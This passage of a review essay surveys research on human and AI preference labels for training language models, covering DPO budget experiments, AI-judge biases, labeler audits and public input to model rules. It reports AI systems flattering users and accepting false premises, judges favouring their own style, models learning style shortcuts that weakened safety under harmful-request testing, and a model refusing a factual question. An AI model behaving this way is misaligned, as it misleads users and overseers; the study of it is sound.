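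The human pairs came from existing datasets, HelpSteer3 for helpfulness and OpenAI's Reddit comparisons for summaries. The researchers trained three base models on each kind of data: Olmo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned each model on the chosen answers, then applied DPO to the pairs. Each trained model answered 2,048 test prompts, and another AI model, gpt-oss-20b, compared its answers with reference answers. The researchers ran each set-up twice with different samples of the data, and the results were consistent.

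With synthetic pairs, most of the improvement in helpfulness came within the first few hundred dollars, and $200 to $400 was enough for a high win rate. Spending more helped little and sometimes hurt. For Olmo 3, raising the budget to $1,000 reduced the win rate from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The researchers suggest that pairs from one small generator and one judge eventually stop giving the model anything new to learn.

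Models trained on human helpfulness pairs barely improved on the base models at budgets up to $1,000. With $13,000 of human pairs, Llama and Qwen beat their best results from synthetic data, but Olmo didn't. Helpfulness wasn't tested at budgets between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data might have caught up with synthetic data for much less than $13,000.

On summaries, human data didn't catch up with synthetic data for any of the three models. Llama's win rate was 59% with $13,000 of human data, compared with 72% for its best synthetic result. A small amount of human data made Qwen worse. Its win rate fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human pairs, and was back to 42% with 6,000 pairs, which would have cost $7,800. With 12,000 pairs, it was still only 53%.

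### What the budget comparison leaves open

This experiment measures the combined value of the synthetic prompts, answers and labels, so it can't isolate the value of the labels. The models also learned to imitate the chosen answers before DPO began. With a $100 budget, a base model had 76 human-labeled examples to learn from about how to behave as an assistant, compared with nearly 10,000 synthetic ones. A developer could instead teach the basic format with cheap synthetic answers and save the human labels for DPO, but Banerjee and colleagues didn't test this.

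The synthetic helpfulness data was also more similar to the test prompts. The researchers modeled it on Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, which supplied those prompts, and filtered it to match that dataset's lengths. The synthetic conversations averaged 180 tokens, the same as Anthropic's, while HelpSteer3 examples averaged 1,052. This mismatch may partly explain the human data's slow start.

For summaries, the scoring rules might have favored the synthetic data. The instructions for gpt-oss-20b required conciseness before coverage or accuracy, and models trained on synthetic summaries wrote an average of 92 tokens, compared with 213 for those trained on human-labeled ones. Shorter summaries didn't always score better, since models trained on a mixture of the two wrote even shorter ones and did worse than the best synthetic models. Still, a rater who cared more about coverage might have seen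 a smaller gap.

Two of the researchers checked the judge by labeling 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time and with the judge 78% and 66% of the time. The judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, but 60% agreement is a low standard for summaries. The two researchers also knew what the study was about, which makes them a poor substitute for independent raters.

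The price of human labels is an assumption too. It comes from a project that paid people to bait a model into harmful answers, which is different work from comparing two summaries. Banerjee and colleagues found that their conclusions held at any price from $1.00 to $1.60, but published prices vary much more than that. At the assumed price, 10,000 pairs would cost $13,000. They would cost $1,500 at $0.15 per pair, the price of human marks with AI rewrites, and $105,000 with lawyers at $10.50 per comparison.

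Synthetic data could also be cheaper. Repeated judging accounted for over 98% of its cost, yet on helpfulness a single judgment matched the majority 91.9% of the time. Judging each pair once would cut its price from about a cent to about a twentieth of a cent, so data that cost $400 would cost about $18. The labels would be somewhat noisier, but probably not enough to change the result on small budgets.

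These results don't show whether a model trained on synthetic data would handle contested questions or dangerous requests as people would want. The helpfulness judge checked for harmful language as well as usefulness, but the test prompts were requests for help, and the researchers didn't try to provoke the models into misbehaving. The results do support buying synthetic data when the aim is a useful assistant and money is short.

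Training on human data can also make a model worse. Models trained on Reddit comments, with readers' votes as the labels, performed worse than the untrained base models in all three families. Restricting the data to four serious question-and-answer forums didn't help. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the votes, which reward humor and visibility as well as helpfulness. Lee and colleagues tried the same dataset and found no meaningful improvement with either human or AI labels once they corrected for length. This suggests that the comments, as well as the votes, are poor training material for an assistant.

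### Sending people the pairs that need them

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a developer could buy mostly synthetic pairs and add some human ones. Almost every mixture did worse than the better of the two pure sources. They had a total budget of $13,000 and spent between 95% and 99% of it on human data. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that the 95% split still bought nearly seven of them for every human pair. On summaries, Llama tuned on mixed data won 52% to 56% of comparisons, less than when tuned on either human or synthetic data alone.

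Lee and colleagues also found no benefit from combining human and AI labels. They trained a reward model on the human summary labels plus AI labels for new pairs. People preferred the model trained with this reward model to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, which isn't a significant difference.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had people correct the labels that an AI judge had probably got wrong, whereas the human labels in the previous two experiments had no particular connection to the judge's mistakes. The judge, a language model, first labels every pair. The researchers then train a reward model on those labels and use it to look for labels that don't fit the general pattern.

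For each pair, the researchers subtract the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the chosen one. A large positive difference strongly supports the AI judge's label. A small or negative difference makes the label doubtful, either because the pair is hard or because the judge made a mistake. Suppose the researchers trust labels with a difference above 2. They keep the label of a pair with a difference of 3. If the difference is −3, they reverse the label without human review because the scores contradict it so strongly. People label pairs starting near −2 and work upward. The researchers then train the next reward model on the human labels and the trusted AI labels, and repeat the process.

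Xu and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's conversations and OpenAI's summaries, which already had human labels to check against. People labeled only 6% to 7% of the pairs, but the corrected labels were about as accurate as full human labeling. Models trained with DPO on the corrected data outperformed models trained on the fully human-labeled data. At $1.40 per human comparison, labeling 7% of 60,000 pairs costs about $5,900, compared with $84,000 for all of them.

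This is a much better use of human labor than adding pairs at random, and Banerjee and colleagues suggest testing targeted human data next. But the method finds labels that are inconsistent with the rest, so it can miss a mistake that the AI judge makes consistently. If the judge always prefers flattery, the reward model will learn to give flattering answers high scores, and people will never see those pairs.

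Xu and colleagues partly guard against this by having people check a sample of the trusted labels before the first round. The sample is fewer than 60 of the 60,000 pairs (less than 0.1%), which is enough to reveal a judge that gets the task wrong, but probably not one that errs only on a few sensitive subjects. A larger random sample would be worth paying for, because checking 1,000 trusted pairs would add only $1,400.

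### Safer training on a model's own answers

Changing the labeler often also changes who writes the answers, especially when a developer simply marks the stronger model's answer as better. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated these two choices in *More is Less*. They gave six models with seven or eight billion parameters the same supervised fine-tuning, then used DPO on pairs built in different ways from the same 10,000 prompts.

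In one version, the model being trained wrote several answers, and a reward model picked the best and worst. In another, GPT-4o or a larger open model wrote the chosen answer, and the model being trained wrote the rejected one. A third version paired answers that people had chosen in the original dataset with answers from the model being trained. A fourth pooled answers from six or eleven models, and the reward model chose from the pool.

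The source of the answers made almost no difference on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Llama 3.1's average score ranged from 0.56 to 0.58, and Qwen 2.5's was 0.63 in every case. To test safety, the researchers trained the models on pairs from safety-related prompts and then tried to get them to comply with 100 harmful requests. Models trained only on their own answers resisted best, followed by those trained on the mixed pools. Models trained on direct pairings with answers from GPT-4o, larger models or the human-chosen set did worst.

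Wang and colleagues think the models trained on direct pairings learned a shortcut. GPT-4o writes so differently from a small model that a simple classifier can tell their answers apart, and the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps. The student could lower the loss by adopting some of GPT-4o's style without learning which requests to refuse. When one model writes both answers, style is less useful for telling them apart.

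This need not conflict with Razin and colleagues' finding that training on pairs of similar refusals can reduce refusals, because they had only two answers per prompt. Picking the best and worst of several answers gives a better chance of finding a pair with the two properties a developer would want, similar style and a clear difference in safety.

The human-chosen answers did poorly because the rejected answers still came from a different writer. Human judgment about which answer is better doesn't help much if the student can reproduce the choice from style alone. The same problem could also affect cheap recipes that always mark a larger model's answer as chosen, such as those used for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3. Those recipes differ from the ones Wang and colleagues tested, because the rejected answers also come from another model. But general benchmarks wouldn't have revealed the problem, so a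 developer has to test safety separately.

### When an AI judge scores an AI-labeled model

If an AI judge labels the training data and an AI judge also scores the finished model, the model can score higher by learning the judge's mistakes. Suppose people care only about the quality of an answer, while the judge scores quality plus length. Training on human labels raises quality by 1.5 points. Training on the judge's labels raises quality by 1 point and length by 1 point. The judge therefore gives the second model 2 points and the first 1.5. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a half-point difference means the judge prefers the model trained on its labels 62% of the time, while people prefer the model trained on human labels at the same rate.

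Testing with a different AI judge reduces the problem only to the extent that the two judges' biases differ. If the second judge gave length half as much weight, it would rate the models equal, and people would still disagree. Banerjee and colleagues used Qwen to label the data and gpt-oss-20b to score the models, so their test isn't fully circular. When a newer Qwen model rescored some of the answers, it agreed with gpt-oss-20b on 84% of helpfulness comparisons and 66% of summaries. AI judges could agree because both are right or because they share a bias, so the human check matters more.

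Sharma and colleagues deliberately used the same model, with the same instructions, to label the training pairs and score the results. They expected this to favor AI feedback, yet plain imitation did as well. But imitation also had an advantage, because a model that copies GPT-4's answers also copies its style, and language models tend to prefer their own writing. The test therefore favored both methods by unknown amounts, and human ratings would be needed to confirm that imitation is as good.

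A preference by GPT-4o for its own style is unlikely to explain the safety result from Wang and colleagues. GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, so such a preference should have made the models trained on its answers look safer, but they were among the least safe. The test has other weaknesses. It used only 100 requests and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gave the answer the worst of five scores.

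People scored the finished models for the main findings of both Lee and colleagues and Li and colleagues, so those findings avoid the circularity. Lee and colleagues did use an AI judge to help choose which version of each model the raters would see, but they did this both for models trained on human labels and for those trained on AI labels. These findings are the strongest evidence that AI labels can satisfy people on everyday tasks.

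But human raters can share an AI judge's weaknesses. Li and colleagues' annotators preferred the more polished answers even as fewer answers met their own standard, which came to light only because the annotators were asked about both. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues argue that trained experts who follow strict policies should remain the gold standard for labels. None of these experiments had doctors or lawyers score the results.

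## Audits of human and AI preference labels

Experiments that replace people with an AI judge usually treat the human label as the right answer. But human labels depend on who the labelers are and what instructions they follow, and labelers can be careless, unsure or biased too. A developer who uses AI labels instead therefore loses less human grounding if the human labels provided little of it.

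### Who InstructGPT's labelers were

OpenAI sent its InstructGPT contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of about 40 replied. According to Ouyang and colleagues, about three-quarters of the 19 were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly 90% had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% (about four people) each, followed by American at 17%.

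*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI developers set values, misreports these limited figures. It describes the labelers as based mostly in Southeast Asia (53%) and the United States (17%). But 53% is the share who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, and 17% is the share with American nationality, so neither figure shows where the labelers lived.

OpenAI's labelers also changed between projects, so its "human feedback" could reflect the judgments of quite different groups. Those who compared summaries two years earlier for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* were more likely to be White and American.

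For InstructGPT, OpenAI tested applicants on ranking answers and spotting sensitive text, and looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers on both. This is a sensible way to find careful workers, but it also favors people who already agree with the researchers. Over 96% of the data was in English. The labelers had to guess what the customer who wrote each prompt wanted. For most of the project, OpenAI selected those customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees.

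The instructions given to labelers mattered at least as much as who the labelers were. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A conscientious labeler could therefore have chosen a helpful but partly false answer for the training data and rejected the same answer during evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues were open about these choices and wrote that they did not claim their labelers, customers or researchers were the right source of preferences.

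### What agreement figures measure

Agreement rates are the most common evidence about the quality of human labels, but studies differ in whose labels they compare. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) introduced preference comparisons that many later studies reuse, and *BeaverTails* (2023) introduced a dataset of safety preferences.

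| Data | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Training labelers with each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Separate, unscreened labelers with each other | 77.3% |
| OpenAI's earlier summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Anthropic's assistant | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |
| *BeaverTails*, at first | Annotators with researchers | 60% to 70% |
| *BeaverTails*, two months later | Annotators with researchers | 88% to 92% |

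Two people who guess will agree half the time, so 63% is lower than it sounds. Suppose every pair has a better answer and each person independently finds it with probability $p$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 73% then means that each person is right about 84% of the time, and agreement of 63% means about 76%.

Some of the disagreement behind Anthropic's 63% agreement rate may have arisen because the crowdworkers and researchers wanted different things, not because the crowdworkers were careless. The researchers had selected crowdworkers who wrote well and had varied conversations with the model, and did not filter them by agreement. If their preferences did differ, training on the crowdworkers' labels was arguably closer to the original idea of human feedback than correcting the labels would have been.

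The *BeaverTails* researchers and annotators at first disagreed so much about what counts as a harmless answer to a harmful prompt that a large part of the rankings was unusable. The team replaced its overly simple criteria, checked at least 10% of each batch, and required 90% agreement before accepting the batch. Annotators then applied the researchers' standard more consistently, but this isn't evidence that other people would accept it.

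### Values in the data, and models behind the labels

Auditors can also examine a dataset's content. *Value Imprint* (2024) classified the human values in three public datasets: Anthropic's comparisons, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and a collection of GPT-4 answers. The most common categories were "wisdom and knowledge" and "information seeking".

This is unsurprising for data about a question-answering assistant, and the frequency of a value doesn't show that labelers preferred it. If 60% of chosen answers and 60% of rejected answers offer information, the labels contain no preference for information. If the rejected share is instead 40%, the labels do contain that preference. Preference tuning trains a model on the difference between chosen and rejected answers, so an audit of values should measure that difference.

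Some supposedly human labels may come from a model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who collect data from people, warns that widely available language models create new problems for studies that rely on written responses. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the vendors that supplied NVIDIA's annotators took several measures to stop them from using language models. These measures suggest that the vendors take the risk seriously, but they don't show how often annotators use models.

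Chatbot use is especially hard to detect in preference labels, because a worker who asks a chatbot which answer is better submits only a click, with no writing to examine. Suppose 30% of workers use a chatbot that always picks the longer answer, and the others pick it half the time. The longer answer then wins 65% of the comparisons. Agreement between workers also rises, because those who use the chatbot all agree with each other, so the contaminated data would look better on the usual quality check.

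### Are recorded choices settled preferences?

People can contradict their own judgments as well as each other's. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many recorded judgments do not reflect settled preferences, and that developers should check whether they do before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same policy question twice, months apart, often gave nearly unrelated answers.

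Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so a change of wording can change it. They call answers that come from confusion or inattention measurement artifacts. Preference tuning treats all three like firm, considered choices.

The researchers looked for inconsistent scores in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. In 44 cases, a person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

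In another dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts were, in the researchers' view, the same request in different words, yet 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the maximum score of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

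The individual cases are convincing, but the totals are much weaker evidence. The researchers chose the 44 PRISM cases because they were inconsistent, so, as they acknowledge, the cases can't be used to estimate what share of all labels are non-attitudes. The 44 came from 136 inconsistent pairs among the 683 they examined. Only 65 of the 136 pairs involved identical answers. In the other 71, someone had scored two different answers differently, which may reflect a real preference.

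An appendix reports a far higher rate of inconsistency, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. The rate hardly changes when the researchers include only pairs with identical prompts. Many of these pairs probably also contain different answers, since PRISM's participants scored several models' answers to the same prompt.

The PluriHarms results have similar problems. The headline inconsistency rate of 35.7% includes four pairs of prompts that the researchers thought should get different ratings. On the three equivalent pairs, 70.8% of ratings were within 15 points of each other. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and a reader could reasonably find a request that mentions "ignoring alarms" more worrying than one that doesn't.

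It is also unclear which reversals the 18.6% figure includes. The detailed results list 17 reversals when only the more consistent annotators vote and 11 when only the less consistent ones do. If the figure includes all 28 reversals, the dataset has about 150 prompts, and filtering out the inconsistent annotators reverses only about 11% of verdicts. Removing a random half of the annotators would also reverse some close verdicts, so the effect of filtering needs to be compared with the effect of random removal.

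The measure used for filtering compares the variation in someone's ratings within a subject, such as self-harm, with the variation in a random selection of their ratings. It doesn't test whether they would rate the same prompt the same way twice. A careful person who rates mild and severe prompts on the same subject differently can therefore look inconsistent. On average, people's ratings varied less within a subject than in random selections, which suggests that most of them had real views.

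Both datasets also use scores, while most preference tuning uses comparisons. Christiano and colleagues found that people are more consistent when comparing than when scoring. A person's scores for two answers can both shift by 20 points in the same direction without changing which one is higher.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) gives some independent support for the idea that circumstances shape preferences. One group read pairs of answers, and another listened to the same answers. The two groups favored the same answer on only 53 of 100 prompts, hardly more than chance. Many of the pairs were close, and the groups agreed more often on pairs with a clear winner.

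The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Ghafouri and colleagues make. Some human labels, particularly on loaded questions or between answers of similar quality, would change if they were collected on another day or in another format. Developers can estimate how many by asking annotators to repeat some items. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-label job would add $250 to its $5,000 cost.

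### Self-preference and preference leakage

AI judges do better on consistency across repeated judgments. In the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, a single AI judgment on helpfulness usually matched the majority of the same judge's repeated judgments. But a judge can also be consistent by repeating the same mistake.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own writing more than the quality deserves. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the biases that earlier research has documented in AI judges, along with length and position biases. A fair test measures how often the judge picks its own answer from pairs that people consider equally good, because a high win rate on other pairs may only mean that the judge's answers are better. If the judge's own style adds half a point to an answer's score, that answer beats an equally good rival 62%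 of the time.

Preference leakage extends this advantage to other models. It can occur when the judge that scores a finished model is the same model that supplied its training data, another version of it or a member of the same family. The trained model picks up some of its teacher's style, and the judge then rewards that style. In the example, a model that picks up half of the style gets a bonus of a quarter of a point and beats an equally good rival 56% of the time. Over 1,000 prompts, the standard error is only about 1.6 percentage points, so a developer would take the 56% win rate for a clear improvement.

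Human evaluation has a similar weakness if the people who labeled the training data also score the finished model. OpenAI dealt with this by bringing in labelers who had produced no training data. The equivalent for AI labels is a judge model from an unrelated family, which helps only as far as its biases differ from those of the model that produced the labels.

### Length, format and flattery

People and AI judges both tend to prefer longer answers. Broukhim and colleagues found that people gave longer answers higher scores, and the effect was about 40% stronger for readers than for listeners. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, length accounted for more than half of the apparent improvement in summaries, whether people or a model had supplied the labels. Human labels therefore already contain length bias, and replacing people with an AI judge may make it stronger or weaker.

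The order of answers affects people as well. Participants in the reading and listening study scored whichever answer came second an estimated 2.6 points higher out of 100. Developers can cheaply reduce this problem for both human and AI labelers by varying the order.

Format is harder to deal with, because headings and worked steps sometimes make an answer better. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 rewarded detail and style even in wrong answers, and their human annotators also preferred a more polished model that gave fewer satisfactory answers. Training can greatly magnify a mild preference, as it did for bold headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment.

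AI judges can also score answers too high. GPT-4o's scores for written answers in PRISM averaged about 10 points higher than those of the users who had received the answers, while outside human readers gave nearly the same average as the users. High scores matter when a developer keeps every answer that scores above 80 or trains directly on a judge's ratings. They don't affect a comparison if both answers gain 10 points, because the difference between them stays the same.

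Flattery means telling users what they want to hear, for example by praising a bad idea or accepting a false claim. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest InstructGPT model, trained on human comparisons, accepted the premise and offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few questions with false premises. If so, the problem came from the choice of prompts, and an AI judge labeling the same prompts would have had no more opportunity to correct it than the human labelers did.

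People may also be unsure whether they want agreement. In the one PRISM case that Ghafouri and colleagues considered a genuine preference, a model agreed with a user's political statement, and the user scored the response 63 on one occasion and 85 on another. An AI judge can also learn to favor agreeable answers from human writing and human labels.

### What models think people like

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared what language models expect people to enjoy with what people respond to online. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They sorted the answers into four levels of engagement, ranking each answer only against others to the same question because a popular question brings more votes to all its answers. They then asked models from four families to write answers aimed at each level.

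To increase engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. On the real websites, engagement had a weak negative relationship with explicit reasoning and a stronger positive one with emotional appeal and memorable expression. The researchers trained a simple predictor on the models' answers and used it to rank real answers. Its rankings correlated slightly negatively with real engagement for all four families, between −0.04 and −0.10. Its top choice was right 24% to 26% of the time, about the same as random guessing among four.

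The researchers then cut overexplained passages from the models' answers and had a model rewrite the answers, which reduced the measured gap by an average of 54.4%. People preferred the revised answers to real ones from the websites in 67.4% of comparisons.

In this study, "AI preference" means what models write when asked to be engaging, which may differ from what they choose as judges. Engagement is also a poor standard for an assistant. Banerjee and colleagues found that training on Reddit votes made models worse, and someone asking about a medicine may need a dull explanation. But the study suggests that when models from different companies are asked to be engaging, their writing differs from what readers enjoy in the same way. If they make the same error as judges, a developer can't remove the bias by combining their votes.

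### Noisy people and biased judges

Much of this bears on the practitioners' rule of thumb that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. The evidence for human noise is good. Broukhim and colleagues calculated the share of variation in scores that came from the answers themselves, as opposed to differences between raters and chance. For a single reader's score, this reliability was only 0.24. If $\rho$ is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of $k$ raters is

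$$R_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

This gives 0.49 for three readers and 0.74 for nine. OpenAI got only one label for most of its InstructGPT comparisons, so it could not average out the noise on those pairs.

A reliability of 0.74 means that another nine people of the same kind would give similar averages, but not that the averages are right. If every reader likes long answers, their scores agree more, which raises the reliability.

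A small example shows what averaging can do. Suppose a short, accurate answer is better than a long, careless one by 1 point. People have a shared liking for length that takes 0.4 off this lead, and each person's judgment also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3. An AI judge's liking for length takes off 1.5, but its random error has a standard deviation of only 1. The average of $n$ labels is then

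$$1-b+\text{random error with standard deviation } \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $b$ is the shared bias and $\sigma$ is the spread of a single judgment. The human average settles at 0.6, in favor of the accurate answer, and the AI average settles at −0.5, in favor of the careless one.

| Labels averaged | Chance that people favor the accurate answer | Chance that the AI judge does |
|---|---|---|
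| 1 | 58% | 31% |
| 25 | 84% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 98% | almost none |

When the AI judge's length bias works against the better answer, collecting more labels makes the human verdict more accurate but the AI verdict more consistently wrong. When the two answers are the same length, the bias has no effect, and a single AI judgment is right 84% of the time, compared with 63% for a single human judgment. It then takes nine people to match the AI judge. This may be why AI labels do so well on everyday tasks, where the judge's biases often don't work against the better answer.

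Preference tuning does much of this averaging without repeated labels, because a model learns from thousands of pairs. Random mistakes on different pairs tend to cancel, so their main effect is that a developer needs more data. But the model learns any bias that appears in all the pairs.

The claim that human labels have little bias is the weakest part of the rule. People tend to prefer long, polished answers, they are influenced by order and wording, and a small team working from one set of instructions can share many other assumptions. If the accurate answer in the example were better by only 0.3 points, 100 people would favor the wrong one more often than not. But human biases vary more from person to person, so a developer can reduce some of them by recruiting a wider range of people. The rule is still a useful warning that buying more labels from one AI judge doesn't have this benefit.

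### What outsiders cannot audit

All these audits depend on data that someone chose to release. Lambert says that very few open models come with human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it, and considers NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets the best examples. Yet *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes removing potentially unsafe prompts and answers before annotators saw them. This spared the annotators, but it left the dataset with little about how people judge dangerous requests. For closed models, *Decoding Alignment* found no further information about the annotators for GPT-4 and OpenAI's later work.

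Instructions to labelers are even scarcer. Lambert says people outside a lab normally never see them. OpenAI published the full InstructGPT instructions in 2022 but later deleted them. They remain available because Lambert recovered a copy. Without the instructions, an auditor who finds that labelers chose cautious answers can't tell whether the labelers preferred caution themselves or were following the instructions.

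AI labels could be easier to audit than human labels. If a developer releases the judge model, its prompt and the response pairs, anyone can repeat the labeling, which is impossible with contractors who have left. But many judges are closed models that their owners can change or withdraw, and the human data used to train them is usually secret.

Even open data would not show how closely a trained model's behavior matches the written specification. To measure that, an auditor would need to have independent readers apply the specification to a sample of pairs, then compare their choices with the labels. The auditor would also need to test how often the trained model follows the labeled preferences on new prompts. If the labels match the specification 85% of the time, the model follows the labels 80% of the time, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, the model's behavior matches the specification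 in about 71% of cases. If both kinds of error favor agreeable answers, the failures will be concentrated in conversations where users most need to be told they are wrong.

For the leading commercial models, outsiders have only a published document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and the finished product. When a model departs from the document, they can't tell whether the cause was the labeling instructions, the people or model that applied them, or the training algorithm.

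## Deployed systems and public input to AI rules

The strongest argument that AI feedback improved human grounding is that people outside the company can read the rules the AI judge follows, object to a sentence and suggest a better one. Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than crowdworkers' choices.

Caputo compares AI models to judges, but the comparison also exposes a weakness in the argument. Judges work out what a rule means by applying it case by case and giving their reasons. A feedback model may apply a constitution to more than a hundred thousand pairs of answers, but developers seldom publish those decisions, so people who read the constitution usually can't see how the model has applied it.

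### A constitution written by a thousand Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tested whether the public could write the rules. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because pilot studies without this screen had produced poor data.

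The participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Everyone had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and contributed 1,127 statements.

The researchers then removed duplicate, unintelligible, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted a statement as irrelevant if it called for something a constitution couldn't bring about, such as the AI reporting illegal activity. This was reasonable, but it meant participants could influence only what Anthropic's training method could change.

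To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups by their votes and gave each statement a score for group-aware consensus:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

The score is the share of one group that agrees with statement $s$, multiplied by the share of the other group that agrees. If one group contains two-thirds of the participants and all of them agree with a statement, but only half of the smaller group does, the statement has 83% support overall but scores 0.5. The cutoff was 0.723, which a statement passes if slightly more than 85% of each group agrees. The formula gives a sizable minority something close to a veto, although Caputo describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

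Anthropic's existing constitution for its Claude models contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction for comparing answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behavior than bad. Participants mostly agreed with each other. On a typical statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was about 75 percentage points.

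### What the public's rules changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human labels for helpfulness. Few other experiments change only the written standard.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K, grade-school math | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating from human raters | 6 | 8 |
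| Harmlessness, Elo rating from human raters | 0 | 22 |

The public's rules didn't make the model less capable. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on them showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large drop for disability. Raters found Anthropic's version slightly more harmless, but its 22-point lead is barely significant and means it won only about 53% of comparisons. The paper's table labels this measure "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but the text describes it as harmlessness.

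The public's constitution also made the model's answers to opinion-survey questions two to three points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because participants had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to take a side. It was more willing to answer questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. A developer who measured human grounding by how closely a model's opinions match a population's would have counted the drop in representativeness as a failure, although the model was doing what participants had asked for.

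The participants set the standard, but a feedback model applied it when labeling, using prompts that Anthropic had already chosen for its own constitution, and other people rated the finished models. When two principles conflicted, the model had to choose between them. The researchers also had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) reported that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow any specific principle.

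Anthropic didn't adopt the public's constitution for its products. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights.

### How much of the public's advice OpenAI took

OpenAI calls its published rules the Model Spec. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged how its models should behave. Each person ranked four answers to each of five to 20 prompts on subjects where the right behavior is debatable, and explained their choices, without reading the Spec itself. Models wrote the answers, three of which represented different opinions about how to respond.

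OpenAI compared people's choices with the Spec by having a reasoning model use the Spec to rank the same answers. When GPT-5 Thinking did the ranking, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI points out that the ranker had already been trained on human preference data, so its agreement with people may come partly from that training. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much the Spec added to the agreement.

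OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. A reasoning model proposed changes and tested which ones made the ranker agree more with the participants, and separately, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher noticed concerns that the automated method missed, such as one about indirect signs of suicidal intent, but couldn't have read responses from a much larger group. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt, and nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

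One change OpenAI adopted clarified that models may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, whatever the politician, party or topic. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, gives the wording before and after, and the new text mostly spells out what the old text already implied. According to the same summary, OpenAI declined to allow political content tailored to particular people, though many participants wanted it, and postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults, though a large share supported it. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of what OpenAI adopted and declined.

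OpenAI had good reasons for caution. A participant who judges one political message can't see what would happen if a campaign sent millions of them, each written for its reader. But the public only helped clarify a rule OpenAI already had, and OpenAI overruled the public on two rules that people wanted to loosen.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* attribute several improvements in the September 2025 update to the process, but don't mention it for the three later updates listed through August 2026. The later updates mainly concerned teenagers, mental health and how models should handle false premises. Survey participants had little chance to raise most of these subjects because OpenAI had chosen the prompts.

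### Rubrics written by the public

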